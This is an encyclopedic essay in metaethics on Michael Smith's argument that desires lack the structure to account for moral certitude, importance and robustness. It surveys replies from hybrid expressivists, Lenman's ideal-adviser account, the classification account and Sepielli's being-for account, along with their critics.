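# Smith's certitude, importance and robustness problem for expressivism

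## Smith's argument that desires have too little structure

The certitude, importance and robustness problem is an objection in metaethics, the study of what moral thought and talk are. It applies to theories that treat moral judgements as a kind of desire. Michael Smith gave the objection its best-known form in his essay *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002, reprinted 2004). People are surer of some moral judgements than of others (certitude), they think some things matter more than others (importance), and some of their convictions last while others fade (robustness). Smith argued that desires have only two features that could account for these three kinds of variation, so moral judgements cannot be desires.

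Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, so someone who judges that lying is wrong has a belief about lying that is true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that she has a desire or a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval of lying, which represents no moral fact. Most non-cognitivists combine this psychological claim with expressivism, the view about language that "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the attitude a speaker expresses by it. Smith argues against the psychological claim, but if he is right, expressivism faces a problem too, since there would be no desire of the required kind for the sentence to express.

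Early non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer held that a person who calls an act wrong states no fact. Their successors wanted to keep more of ordinary moral talk. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to justify talk of moral truth, belief and error without positing moral facts that explain them. Smith's objection threatens quasi-realists most. According to Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, they must start from desire-like states and still account for the belief-like features that we ordinarily take moral judgements to have. One of these features is that people can be more or less confident in their moral judgements.

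Smith begins from what he calls the "Janus-faced" character of evaluative judgement, of which moral judgement is one kind. Someone who judges an action desirable seems to have a belief, because she can hold that judgement with more or less confidence and on better or worse grounds. But she also seems to have a desire, because the judgement can lead her to act, so far as she is rational, without any extra desire to do whatever she happens to value. Cognitivists have tended to take the belief-like side for granted and work on explaining the motivation, while non-cognitivists have done the reverse. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) argues that neither group can treat the two features separately, because how sure a person is affects how strongly her values move her.

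### Certitude, importance and robustness

Certitude is how confident a person is in a moral judgement, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Importance is how much value, or how strong a reason, the person ascribes to what they are judging. Robustness is how stable their confidence is as they get new information and reflect.

Two moral judgments can differ in importance even when someone holds them with equal certitude. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, is as confident that lying is wrong as that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but he judges torture to be much worse. Someone can also be less certain of the judgment with greater importance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who has a low credence, or degree of belief, that an autonomous life has great intrinsic value, and a high credence that bodily pleasure has moderate intrinsic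 value.

Robustness is easier to confuse with certitude, because people who are sure of something often stick to it. MacAskill and colleagues separate them with two cases. In the first, a person is very confident in her moral opinions, but they change depending on which newspaper she has read. In the second, a person has a very low credence that insects have moral rights, having seen hardly any evidence. After she looks into the question, her credence is the same but much harder to shift.

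The cases matter because they block a simple reply for the non-cognitivist, that being certain just is having a desire that would survive further information. Danielsson (2009), in *Om moraliska övertygelsers styrka*, thinks this reply is less hopeless than it looks. If someone drops a view at the first obvious objection, people tend to conclude that he was never so sure of it, and "firmly convinced" is a common way of saying "strongly convinced". So stability may be one of the things people mean by certainty, but it cannot be the only one, because what the newspaper reader does today depends on how sure she is today, however she will feel tomorrow. A non-cognitivist still has to say what that present confidence is.

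Smith applies robustness only to confidence. Makins points out that importance can change too. Someone who reads about the successes of non-violent protest may come to think political activism is more important, and also become surer that it is good. This does not affect Smith's argument, which depends on how many features a judgement has at a single moment.

### The argument from structure

Smith's reasoning, set out in steps, runs as follows.

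1. Moral judgements vary in certitude, importance and robustness, and each can vary independently of the others.
2. Desires have only two features that could do any work here: their strength, and the stability of that strength over time as the person learns and reflects.
3. Stability over time accounts for robustness.
4. Strength is then the only thing left to account for both certitude and importance. Since those two vary independently, one quantity cannot be both.
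5. So moral judgements are not desires.

If a non-cognitivist takes the strength of a desire to be the certainty of the judgement, she cannot distinguish a confident judgement that something is slightly good from an equally confident judgement that it is extremely good. If she instead takes it to be the degree of value ascribed, she cannot account for doubt. Most non-cognitivists would choose the second option. Tresan (2003), in *Commentary on Michael Smith's "Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation"*, finds robustness and importance fairly easy for them to explain and certitude hard, and the later debate has mostly been about certitude.

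Lars Bergström had already published the core of this argument in Swedish, in his 1990 textbook on value theory, *Grundbok i värdeteori*. His target was emotivism, an older form of non-cognitivism on which moral judgements are likings and dislikings. He observed that liking seems to vary only in strength, and that the emotivist has already used strength to account for the value ascribed to the object. Björkholm (2018), in *Moralisk övertygelsegrad och kognitivismens eventuella överlägsenhet*, credits Bergström with the broad outline and Smith with the fuller version.

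Bergström also restricted his argument in a way that has shaped the later debate. According to Danielsson's account of the textbook, he allowed that an emotivist can explain moral doubt that comes from doubt about the facts, as when a person is unsure whether an act is right because she is unsure what its consequences will be. But he thought the emotivist could not explain fundamental moral uncertainty, the kind that would remain if she knew all the non-moral facts, such as uncertainty about whether consequences are what makes acts right. Smith similarly restricts his own argument to judgements that do not derive from others, such as the judgement that pleasure is desirable in itself.

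One could keep non-cognitivism by accepting steps 2 to 4 and denying step 1. Makins mentions this reversal, which concludes that there is no moral doubt because moral judgements are desires and desires cannot vary in the way that certitude does. Hardly anyone wants to accept that conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues call it incredible and note that the leading non-cognitivists agree that a metaethical theory has to explain fundamental moral uncertainty instead of explaining it away.

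Replacing desires with some other practical attitude does not help either. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard proposed that a judgement about what one ought to do, all things considered, is a plan to do it. Desires at least have strengths, but it is doubtful that plans come in degrees, so MacAskill and colleagues think Gibbard faces the problem for importance as well as for certitude. They mention Richard Holton's work on partial intentions, the tentative intentions a person has while still weighing two courses of action. But partial intentions are inputs to a decision, and Gibbard needs the settled intention that results from one.

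### Confidence, value and motivation

Smith thinks a theory must explain how the three features bear on action, as well as leave room for each of them. If a rational person thinks two options equally desirable but is more confident about one, she will be more strongly motivated towards that one. If she is equally confident about both, she will be more strongly motivated towards the one she considers more important. When confidence and importance favour different options, either can prevail. Smith relies here on a commonsense picture given by Lenman (2003) in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, in which great confidence in something minor sometimes outweighs faint confidence in something major and is sometimes outweighed by it.

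Some invented numbers show why a single strength will not do. Suppose that rational motivation equals credence multiplied by value, and that a person makes these two judgements:

| Judgement | Credence | Value ascribed | Motivation now | Motivation if she became certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| B | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | 10 |

If each judgement is just a desire with a certain strength, A and B are the same: two desires of strength 4.5. Yet she is almost sure of A and more doubtful than not about B, and the difference has consequences. Convince her of both and B becomes twice as strong a motive as A. Nothing about two equal desires would lead anyone to expect that. (The multiplication is only for convenience. Any rule on which motivation rises with both credence and value will produce pairs like this.)

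Tresan is not sure that rationality requires what Smith says it does. A parent may give up her life to spare her child an unjust imprisonment, while granting that the result is worse overall, and it sounds wrong to call her irrational. If people may rationally do what they judge to be less valuable, it is unclear why their motivation must follow their confidence about value. He also suggests that non-cognitivists could accept Smith's requirement and say that calling it a requirement of rationality itself expresses an attitude, namely acceptance of a norm. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but a norm of being moved more by what one is surer of doesn't help someone who cannot yet say what being surer is. Tresan grants that the reply works only once non-cognitivists have an adequate account of certitude.

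Smith thinks his own cognitivist theory can explain certitude, importance and robustness, as well as the link between judgment and motivation. On this theory, to judge an action desirable in certain circumstances is to believe that one would advise oneself to do it if one were best placed to give advice. A person is best placed when she is free of all cognitive limitations and rational failings, and her advice depends on the desires she would then have. Certitude is the degree of this belief, and robustness is its stability. Importance is part of the belief's content, namely how strongly her idealised self would want her to act. Coherence links the belief to motivation. Someone who believes that she would want herself to help if her desires were fully coherent, but who has no desire to help, has a less coherent mind than she would have with that desire. Rational people tend towards coherence,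 so their desires tend to match such beliefs.

It is doubtful that everybody means this by "desirable". Ridge cites Richard Holton's example of the Muggletonians, a sect whose members concluded from the biblical story of the tree of knowledge that reason and knowledge do great harm and should be shunned. A Muggletonian would have seen his fully informed self as something like Satan, hardly as a source of advice, and it is implausible that he failed to understand moral words. Smith has also changed his mind about parts of the theory. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still defends a view of this type, but he now thinks the approach that led him to it in his 1994 book fails.

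The objection to non-cognitivism does not depend on this theory, though, because any cognitivist can appeal to two things that vary, the degree of a belief and the amount of value the belief is about.

### Wanting to want

Smith anticipates one repair, which is to add a second desire. Perhaps Mary's judgement that it is right to keep her promises is a desire to desire to keep them. Importance would then be the strength of her first-order desire to keep her promises, and certitude the strength of her second-order desire to have that first-order desire.

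Smith objects that the assignment looks arbitrary, since nothing seems to favour placing importance in the first-order desire and certitude in the second-order one over the reverse. Smith also objects that the proposal gets motivation wrong. It makes the first-order desire only something that Mary wants to have, and a desire that a person merely wants to have does not motivate her. As Lenman reports the point, strong second-order desires would always defeat weak ones, and a near-certain trifle would always beat an uncertain matter of great importance.

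Tresan defends a somewhat different version of the repair. He imagines a choice between some autonomy and some pleasure. The person takes the autonomy to be worth 10 if it is good at all and 0 if it is not, and the pleasure to be worth 9 either way. Unless her confidence that autonomy is good is above 0.9, she should take the pleasure, even though her desire for autonomy is stronger. So some further state must be adding to one desire or opposing the other. Tresan suggests a second-order desire to act on the first-order one. She actually has both desires and both motivate her, so Smith's complaint about motivation no longer applies. Tresan leaves open how the two combine, but if their strengths simply add up, a large enough desire for autonomy would move her even when she had no confidence that autonomy is good.

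Tresan replies that whether the charge of arbitrariness holds depends on the evidence. If there are good independent grounds for non-cognitivism, and a higher-order desire is the nearest thing to certitude that non-cognitivists can find, then identifying the two is no longer arbitrary. This is fair, but it will only persuade people who already have those grounds. Danielsson offers a more direct reason for the ordering. If judging something good is liking it, then confidence in the judgement is naturally an attitude towards the liking, and nobody would be tempted to reverse the order.

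MacAskill and colleagues, who call the proposal an "attitudinal ladder", repeat the charge of arbitrariness and add two objections. One is that desire has no natural maximum, whereas credence has a maximum of 1. Complete indifference might serve as the bottom of a scale of desire, but it is hard to say what it would be to want something completely. Danielsson had suggested using satisfaction, which seems to be an attitude and which people do speak of as complete. It is a further question whether satisfaction could also obey the rules of probability, and the same difficulty arises for more elaborate forms of non-cognitivism.

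Their other objection involves an evil demon who will harm your family unless you desire always to keep your promises, but who does not care whether you actually keep them. You would then have a very strong desire to have this desire, but you would be no more certain than before that you have any reason to keep all your promises. Tresan's version escapes this case because the demon is indifferent to what anyone does, but a demon who rewarded people for acting on the desire would raise the same problem for it. The natural response is that only some second-order desires count as certitude. Danielsson had already distinguished liking a thing for its own properties from liking one's liking of it for what the liking brings about, and the demon's victim has only the second kind of motive. This distinction excludes the demon case, but it does not yet explain why the remaining second-order desires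 should amount to confidence.

All these repairs try to find certitude in desires alone. Ridge noticed that Smith's argument depends on an unstated premise that certitude must come from desires alone, and that nothing in Smith's definition of non-cognitivism supports this premise. The definition rules out beliefs about evaluative matters, but a non-cognitivist can still say that a moral judgement also includes an ordinary, non-moral belief, which would have its own degree of confidence.

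## Placing uncertainty in a belief that accompanies the desire

Suppose a utilitarian judges that it is right to keep to a vegetarian diet. On the simplest view of the kind Ridge has in mind, her judgement consists of approval of whatever maximises overall happiness and a belief that a vegetarian diet does so. The non-cognitivist can say that her certitude is the degree of this belief, while the strength of her approval accounts for importance. Philosophers call this kind of view hybrid or ecumenical expressivism because it combines a desire-like attitude with a belief.

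MacAskill and colleagues reject the view but grant that it has a further advantage. On this view, the utilitarian can judge that she ought to keep to the diet even on a day when she has no desire to do so, because she can still have her general approval. Similarly, a listless person can want, in a general way, to get some work done today without wanting to do any particular piece of work.

### Why adding a belief is not cognitivism

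Ridge argues that a non-cognitivist can let beliefs into moral judgement without giving up non-cognitivism. Cognitivists hold that anyone who makes a moral judgement must have a belief with a particular content. For Smith it is a belief about what one would want if one were fully informed and coherent, and for followers of G. E. Moore it is a belief about a special non-natural property. On the hybrid view, the belief need not have any particular content. A utilitarian who believes that lying reduces happiness and a religious person who believes that God forbids it can both judge that lying is wrong, even if neither shares the other's belief.

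Ridge's other reason concerns truth. Suppose a religious woman says that it is desirable for Jones to tell the truth, and thereby expresses, among other things, her conviction that God favours it. An atheist can agree that she has this conviction but deny that God's favouring it would make her statement true. In denying this he expresses his own attitude towards a different standard. So a belief can accompany a moral judgement without fixing the judgement's truth conditions. The argument depends on a minimalist theory of truth, on which calling a moral claim true is little more than making the claim oneself. Ridge assumes such a theory without defending it.

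### The ideal adviser

Ridge's own version replaces happiness with the approval of an ideal adviser. To judge an action desirable is to want to do what a certain kind of adviser would recommend, and to believe that this adviser would recommend the action. Ridge leaves open what kind of adviser this is. A competent speaker might insist that an ideal adviser must be altruistic, and might doubt that full information makes people altruistic, since it could just as well make them jaded. Somebody else might require a concern for equality. Each person's desire to follow one kind of adviser plays the role that a concept of goodness plays for the cognitivist.

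This proposal answers Smith even for underived judgements, the only ones his argument covers. To be fairly sure that pleasure is good in itself is to be fairly sure that the adviser would approve of pleasure for its own sake. Importance is how strongly the adviser would approve.

Ridge's account also correctly predicts how certitude affects motivation. If someone wants to do things with a certain feature, the surer she is that an act has the feature, the more strongly she will be moved to do it. If she thinks that the adviser would value pleasure above knowledge, but is much less sure that he would value pleasure at all, it can make sense for her to choose knowledge. Everyone needs some explanation of how confidence affects motivation in non-moral cases, and Ridge can use the same one here.

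Lenman makes the adviser an improved version of oneself, for instance a cleverer and fully informed one. He finds four things that can vary when a person judges that she ought to do something:

- how strongly she actually wants to do it;
- how strongly she actually wants to act as her improved self would want her to act;
- how strongly, in her opinion, her improved self would want her to do it, which is importance;
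- how confident she is that her improved self would want her to do it, which is certitude.

Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to quit smoking, but he has no idea whether that self thinks he should be married by now. The two actual desires measure how much a person cares about doing what he judges he ought to do. He can be sure that his improved self badly wants him to stop smoking, care only a little, and light another cigarette. This is weakness of will, which critics often say non-cognitivists cannot explain. Smith found too little structure in expressivism to account for both certitude and importance, but Lenman's account has enough structure for both and for weakness of will.

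He also repairs the proposal that a moral judgement is a desire to desire something. The person must have the second-order desire because she thinks her improved self would want her to have the first-order desire, and certitude is her confidence that it would. This removes the arbitrariness Smith complained of, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem of the demon who will harm her family unless she desires to keep her promises. Her improved self would surely want her to have that desire, and she could be certain of this while doubting that she has any reason to keep the promises. Lenman's main version does better, because the demon doesn't care whether she keeps them and so gives her improved self no new reason to want her to.

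Lenman offered these accounts as counterexamples to Smith's claim that no non-cognitivist account could work, without claiming that either is true. He also didn't think the belief had to be part of a moral sentence's meaning. A pure expressivist could treat it as the ground that distinguishes moral attitudes from other desires. Much later, Lenman (2019) argued in *An ecumenical matter?* that hybrid expressivism in effect collapses back into the pure kind and that its supposed advantage is illusory. The choice between hybrid and pure expressivism makes little difference to the problem of certitude, because the main objection concerns the content of the belief.

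### Doubting the adviser

The utilitarian could lose confidence in her diet by coming to doubt either that it maximises happiness or that maximising happiness is what makes acts right. If she is certain that the diet maximises happiness, the simple hybrid view implies that she is certain it is right, even if she is unsure whether happiness is all that matters. The belief therefore accounts for her empirical uncertainty but not her fundamental moral uncertainty. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson raised this objection in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* (2009), on which MacAskill and colleagues base their discussion.

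Replacing happiness with an adviser does not help. The non-cognitivist must describe the adviser in non-moral terms, because otherwise the belief about him would be a moral belief. But whatever the description, a person can be certain that an adviser who fits it would approve of an act and still be unsure whether this makes the act right. Ridge cannot easily reject this argument, since he used much the same one against Smith. If two competent speakers can disagree about whether a fully informed adviser is an ideal one, then a single speaker can be unsure about it.

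Lenman had considered something close to this. He thinks his desire to follow his improved self should also count as an evaluative judgement, and that it does so because he believes his improved self would also want him to follow that self. Confidence in his improved self is then confidence that it would endorse its own authority. This confidence can fall short of certainty, because someone who became perfectly clever and informed might conclude that these qualities had been overrated.

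People probably do have doubts like that, but they are not the doubts at issue. Someone drawn to a vengeful adviser can be sure that the adviser would approve of himself and still wonder whether vengeance is right. Conversely, suppose an adviser cares only about maximising happiness. If people who try to maximise happiness tend to produce less of it, he will recommend that they be guided by something else. (Ridge points out that a conception of the good can be self-effacing in this way.) Learning this should make a utilitarian less confident that her adviser wants her to be guided by him, but it gives her no reason to doubt that happiness is what matters.

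Lenman adds that most people look up to more than one adviser. A religious believer might trust both a fully informed self and a self who obeys God completely. She might then wonder whether the informed self would still believe in God, or whether God wants believers to know all the facts. Doubt about one adviser becomes doubt about whether the other would agree with it, and much moral doubt may be like this.

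None of Lenman's four quantities measures a person's uncertainty about which adviser is right when she already knows what each would say. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. An impartial adviser would tell her to buy the nets, and a more partial one would let her have the meal. Alice can be certain of what each would say and still not know which adviser is right.

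Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, raises a different objection, that Lenman's account makes confidence too intellectual. People may sometimes use "confidence" to mean how well they expect a judgement to survive further improvement. But the confidence Smith asks about is closer to a willingness to rely on the judgement when something one values is at stake, and unreflective people have that without any opinions about their improved selves.

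In 2003 Ridge responded to the problem by doubting that there is much left to explain. He thinks ordinary people understand being asked how sure they are that pleasure is good for its own sake, and his account can make sense of their answers. But he doubts that they would understand being asked how confident they are in their own concept of goodness, such as a concept of it as obedience to God. People can be more or less confident that a concept applies to something, but it is unclear what more or less confidence in the concept itself would be. A quasi-realist only has to account for features of moral judgement that common sense clearly recognises, so perhaps Ridge can leave out confidence in a concept. He can still say how robust a person's conception of the good is by asking how easily new information would change her desire to follow that kind of adviser.

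Much of the oddness of Ridge's question seems to come from the word "concept". "How sure are you that whatever God commands is good?" is an ordinary question that believers do ask. Ridge is right that the problem is smaller than the one Smith posed, since Ridge's account still handles doubts about what the adviser would say. But doubt about a standard limits confidence in every judgement that rests on it. If the utilitarian is only 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and sees no other case for her diet, she should not be more than 60 per cent confident that the diet is right, however good her evidence about its effects.

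### Adding the strength of the desire

Ridge came to agree that his account needed something more, and in *Ecumenical Expressivism* (2007) he made certitude depend on two factors. These are the person's confidence that the adviser would approve of the act, as before, and the strength of her desire to follow that kind of adviser, relative to her other desires. A utilitarian who doubts utilitarianism would then have a relatively weaker desire to follow the utilitarian adviser. This is somewhat plausible, since people who begin to doubt a principle often become less keen to act on it.

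He chose relative strength because of depression, which can weaken all of a person's desires together. If certitude depended on absolute strength, a depressed person would become less certain of all her moral judgements. Relative strength can stay the same when everything weakens at once. MacAskill and colleagues take the natural definition to be a ratio, the strength of the desire divided by a weighted average of the strengths of all her other desires. They argue that certitude defined in this way goes wrong in other cases. Some invented numbers make this easy to see:

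| Situation | Desire to follow the adviser | Average of her other desires | Relative strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To begin with | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| She falls in love | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| She becomes depressed | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The adviser enthrals her | 12 | 3 | 4 |

When she falls in love, her desires concerning one person become much stronger and raise the average strength of her desires from 3 to 6. The relative strength of her desire to follow the adviser drops from 2 to 1, so on Ridge's account she becomes less certain of her moral judgements, although she has not changed her mind about anything moral. A craving for ice cream would have a smaller effect of the same kind, and she would become more certain again once it passed. If Ridge switches to absolute strength, love and cravings no longer affect her certainty, but depression halves the strength of her desire to follow the adviser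 from 6 to 3 and so makes her less certain, which is the result he wanted to avoid.

Ridge added the example of the enthralling adviser in the 2018 paper in which he accepts these objections and gives up the account. Someone meets her ideal adviser, is captivated by his magnificent appearance, and comes to want much more strongly to follow his advice. It would be absurd if this made her surer that knowledge is good for its own sake. The case seems more damaging than the one about love, because here the desire grows in both relative and absolute strength. It also counts against a repair that a defender might try, comparing the desire only with her desires to follow other advisers. This would exclude her desires about romance and ice cream, but the adviser's looks would still make her keener to follow him than his rivals.

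Ridge also did not say how to combine a degree of belief with the strength of a desire to get a number between 0 and 1. One could turn a ratio *r* into *r*/(1 + *r*), so that 2 becomes about 0.67 and 1 becomes 0.5. But the result reaches 1 only if a person has no other desires. It is hard to believe that having any other desire prevents her from being completely certain that torture is wrong. This lack of a natural maximum is the normalisation problem, which the attitudinal ladder also faces. Comparing moral with non-moral confidence raises a related difficulty.

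### Hesitation over borderline cases

In *Non-Cognitivism and the Classification Account of Moral Uncertainty*, Eriksson and Francén Olinder (2016) also explain certitude without appealing to desire, and they look for a belief better suited to fundamental uncertainty. They argue that fundamental uncertainty is uncertainty about how to classify something, and that it occurs outside morality too.

*We are all smug* (Ruokonen 2020) reports two of their examples. Someone can know all the measurements of a piece of furniture and still be unsure whether its back is big enough to make it a chair rather than a stool. She can also hesitate over whether the Pope is a bachelor, and perhaps decide that he is, but more slowly than she would for an ordinary unmarried man. On this account, people are disposed to sort acts much as they sort furniture, and their moral standards can be just as indeterminate.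 People also do not fully know their own standards. They can apply a standard without being able to state it in full, and wishful thinking can distort how they apply it. So someone may know all the facts about an act and still be unsure what her own standard implies.

This improves on the ideal adviser account because it allows uncertainty about an act even when all the non-moral facts about the act itself are known. But Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, reply that it faces the same problem as the earlier accounts. The utilitarian may see at once that her diet meets her standard and still doubt that the standard is correct.

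Eriksson and Francén Olinder have another proposal for that kind of doubt, the projectivist account. People tend to project their moral standards onto the world and treat them as representing moral properties that exist independently. On this account, to doubt a standard is to believe that it may misrepresent those properties. According to non-cognitivism there are no such properties, so the belief rests on a mistake, but people can hold mistaken beliefs with more or less confidence.

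Bykvist and Olson object that people can make moral judgements without considering whether those judgements represent objective facts. This does not worry Ruokonen much, because the belief might form only when someone starts to question her standard. Bykvist and Olson's other objection looks harder to meet. A convinced non-cognitivist who realises that her doubt consists in a false belief ought to give up that belief, and then she can no longer doubt her own standards. It would be very strange if accepting a metaethical theory could stop a person wondering whether happiness is all that matters. The proposal is especially unwelcome to quasi-realists, who hoped to show that ordinary moral doubt is legitimate.

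Ridge also attacks the classification account by denying that hesitation over a borderline case is uncertainty. He borrows an example from Stephen Schiffer in which Sally is considering whether Tom, who has lost some of his hair, is bald. She is ambivalent about what to call him, but she does not think she has missed some fact about his baldness. People who are uncertain usually feel that further investigation might help. They also agonise over fundamental moral questions, such as whether the meaning that a child would give their lives matters more than the pleasures they would have without one, whereas nobody agonises over whether Tom is bald.

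This seems right about the Pope and the stool. It is less convincing when a person does not know what her own standard is, because she could then find out by reflecting on how she sorts cases. But she would be learning a fact about her own dispositions, and she could then still ask whether her standard was the right one to have.

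## Placing uncertainty in the structure of the attitude

In *Normative Uncertainty for Non-Cognitivists* (2012), Andrew Sepielli tried to answer Smith by locating certitude in the desire-like attitude itself rather than in an added belief. He thought this attitude had more parts than Smith allowed. He took the additional parts from Mark Schroeder, who had introduced them to explain how expressivists should understand the word "not".

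### Being for

Expressivists can say that "murdering is wrong" gets its meaning from disapproval of murdering. But moral words also occur in sentences that express no disapproval. Shiller's example in *The Problem of Other Attitudes* is the judgment that insurance fraud is wrong if stealing is wrong, which someone could make without disapproving of either. The Frege–Geach problem is to explain what moral words mean in such complex sentences.

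Even negation is hard for expressivists to explain, because "Jon thinks murdering is wrong" has three places for a "not", each giving a different meaning, while "Jon disapproves of murdering" has only two.

| What Jon thinks | As disapproval | As being for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He thinks murdering is wrong | He disapproves of murdering | He is for blaming for murdering |
| He does not think murdering is wrong | He does not disapprove of murdering | He is not for blaming for murdering |
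| He thinks murdering is not wrong | No place for the "not" | He is for not blaming for murdering |
| He thinks not murdering is wrong | He disapproves of not murdering | He is for blaming for not murdering |

An expressivist could fill the gap with a new attitude and say that Jon tolerates murdering. But then she has to explain why disapproving of something is inconsistent with tolerating it. The explanation is easy for beliefs, because someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not has one attitude towards two contradictory contents. Disapproval and toleration are two attitudes towards the same content, murdering, so their inconsistency cannot be explained by a contradiction between contents.

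In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder proposed that all moral judgements involve a single practical attitude, being for, directed at some further response to an action. If Jon thinks murdering is wrong, he is for blaming people for it. If he thinks it is not wrong, he is for not blaming people for it. The two judgements involve the same attitude towards contradictory contents, as contradictory beliefs do.

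Sepielli saw that this also gives Smith the two quantities he asked for. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blaming is. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. Someone who only suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming people severely for it.

Sepielli also claimed that any non-cognitivism able to solve the Frege–Geach problem can answer Smith too. Non-cognitivists have to solve the Frege–Geach problem anyway, so if Sepielli is right, Smith's argument gives no additional reason to reject their view. The claim is plausible if Smith requires only a second quantity that can vary independently of importance. But such a quantity could have nothing to do with confidence, so it also matters whether degrees of being for behave like degrees of confidence.

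### Whether being for behaves like confidence

In *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2012) argue that being for behaves quite differently. They first ask whether it comes in degrees. Desires do, but plans and intentions may not, and Sepielli says little about which of these being for resembles. This is their weakest objection, because Schroeder describes being for as a motivating state akin to desire. If he is right, there is no special reason to doubt that it comes in degrees.

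If being for is like desire, though, it should weaken when a person becomes depressed. Suppose that depression leaves a woman listless, and she is less strongly for praising charity work than she used to be. On Sepielli's account, she has become less certain that charity work is right. But her listlessness does not make her less certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and it is hard to see why it should affect her moral certainty. She may well have lost interest in being moral without coming to doubt what is moral. Bykvist and Olson note that Lenman's and Ridge's accounts avoid this result, so in this respect Sepielli's is worse than its predecessors.

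Being for also differs from certitude in the reasons a person can have for it. If the demon who threatens your family demanded that you be for praising male circumcision, you would have an excellent reason to be for praising it, but no reason to be more confident that it is right. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, and they have no generally accepted way to distinguish such reasons from the right kind. Cognitivists don't need one here, because on their view certitude doesn't consist in being for anything.

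In Bykvist and Olson's other example, a utilitarian is certain that murder is wrong but thinks that blaming people for it reduces happiness, so he is not for blaming them. This seems more damaging than the demon case, because a defender of Sepielli could exclude threats and bribes as irrelevant, but the utilitarian is applying his own moral view to the question of whom to blame. One could replace blame with some other response, such as avoiding the act, but a utilitarian could in principle find that any response does more harm than good.

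### Comparing moral and non-moral confidence

A person can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. For a cognitivist, this is a comparison between two degrees of belief. For Sepielli, it is a comparison between a degree of belief and a degree of being for, and Bykvist and Olson doubt that such a comparison is meaningful. Even if both attitudes ran from 0 to 1, sharing a range would not make their degrees comparable. Exam marks and humidity both run from 0 to 100 per cent, but saying that a student's mark was higher than yesterday's humidity only makes sense as a comparison of the numbers.

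Schroeder's book suggests a possible reply, which is to treat ordinary belief as a kind of being for too. To believe that 2 + 2 = 4 is then to be for proceeding as if 2 + 2 = 4, and the comparison is between two degrees of the same attitude. Bykvist and Olson raise three objections. The earlier problems now apply to every belief, so depression should make people less sure of arithmetic, and a demon could make them surer of it by threatening their families. Expressivism also loses much of its motivation, since its supporters started from the idea that moral judgements and ordinary beliefs are very different states of mind. Finally, Schroeder himself argues that the resulting theory cannot give meanings to sentences about what is possible or about the past and future.

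The last of these difficulties also bears on Sepielli's larger claim that whatever solves the Frege–Geach problem answers Smith. He could be right, but if the best candidate for a solution fails for ordinary sentences about tomorrow, non-cognitivists do not yet have a solution.

### A maximum for being for

Sepielli also has to solve the normalisation problem by saying what counts as the maximum degree of being for. An anonymous referee suggested to Bykvist and Olson that a person is for something to degree 1 when there is nothing she is more for. They reply that anyone who was more certain of utilitarianism than of any other moral theory would then have to be fully certain of it.

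Sepielli copies the solution from probability theory, which gives probability 1 to the set of all possible events. For example, it cannot be more likely to rain than to either rain or not rain. By analogy, he says that a person is for, to degree 1, the set of all possible relations to an action. So she is for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1, which corresponds to her certainty that the action either is or is not wrong.

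This gives him a possible reply about depression. If degrees of being for are always relative to this maximum, and depression halves the strength of every instance of being for, including the maximum, then a degree of 0.8 stays at 0.8. Falling in love would not change the degree either, though it did on Ridge's account, because the degree is not measured against a person's other desires. Both points hold only if the idea of a maximum makes sense.

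Bykvist and Olson first ask what someone who is for "blaming or not blaming" is motivated to do. She will do one or the other whatever she thinks, feels or decides, so there seems to be nothing that the motivation could bring about. In their later book, MacAskill and colleagues object more mildly, calling this a curious motivating state but allowing that Sepielli could insist that such certainty simply consists in being in it.

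They put more weight on a different consequence. Suppose that someone is 0.8 certain that breaking promises is wrong. Then, on Sepielli's account, she has these attitudes:

| What she is for | Degree |
| --- | --- |
| Blaming or not blaming for breaking promises | 1 |
| Blaming for breaking promises | 0.8 |
| Not blaming for breaking promises | 0.2 |

She is more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. If being more for one thing than another means preferring it, she prefers a tautology to the thing she favours. Bykvist and Olson compare someone who is for being happy but slightly more for being free. By the same reasoning, he would have to prefer the tautology "being happy or not being happy" to happiness, and it is hard to believe that anyone should.

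The attitudes in the table violate a principle of preference logic called disjunction interpolation. Applied here, the principle is that if you like *X* at least as much as not-*X*, you must rank "*X* or not-*X*" no higher than *X* and no lower than not-*X*. This is compelling because a disjunction comes true only if one of its disjuncts does. If blaming is worth 8 to her and not blaming is worth 2, then "blaming or not blaming" will bring her either 8 or 2. It is reasonable to value it at some average of the two, depending on how likely each is, but not at 10. The probability of a disjunction of two exclusive possibilities, however, is the sum of their probabilities. So even if an attitude that works like desire has a maximum, its strengths will average across such a disjunction, when degrees of certitude should add.

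Sepielli could deny that being more for something is preferring it, since being for is a technical notion that he may define as he likes. Bykvist and Olson reply that he would need a difference between being for and preference that explains why it is all right to be more for the tautology. They doubt that he can find one if being for is still a motivating state.

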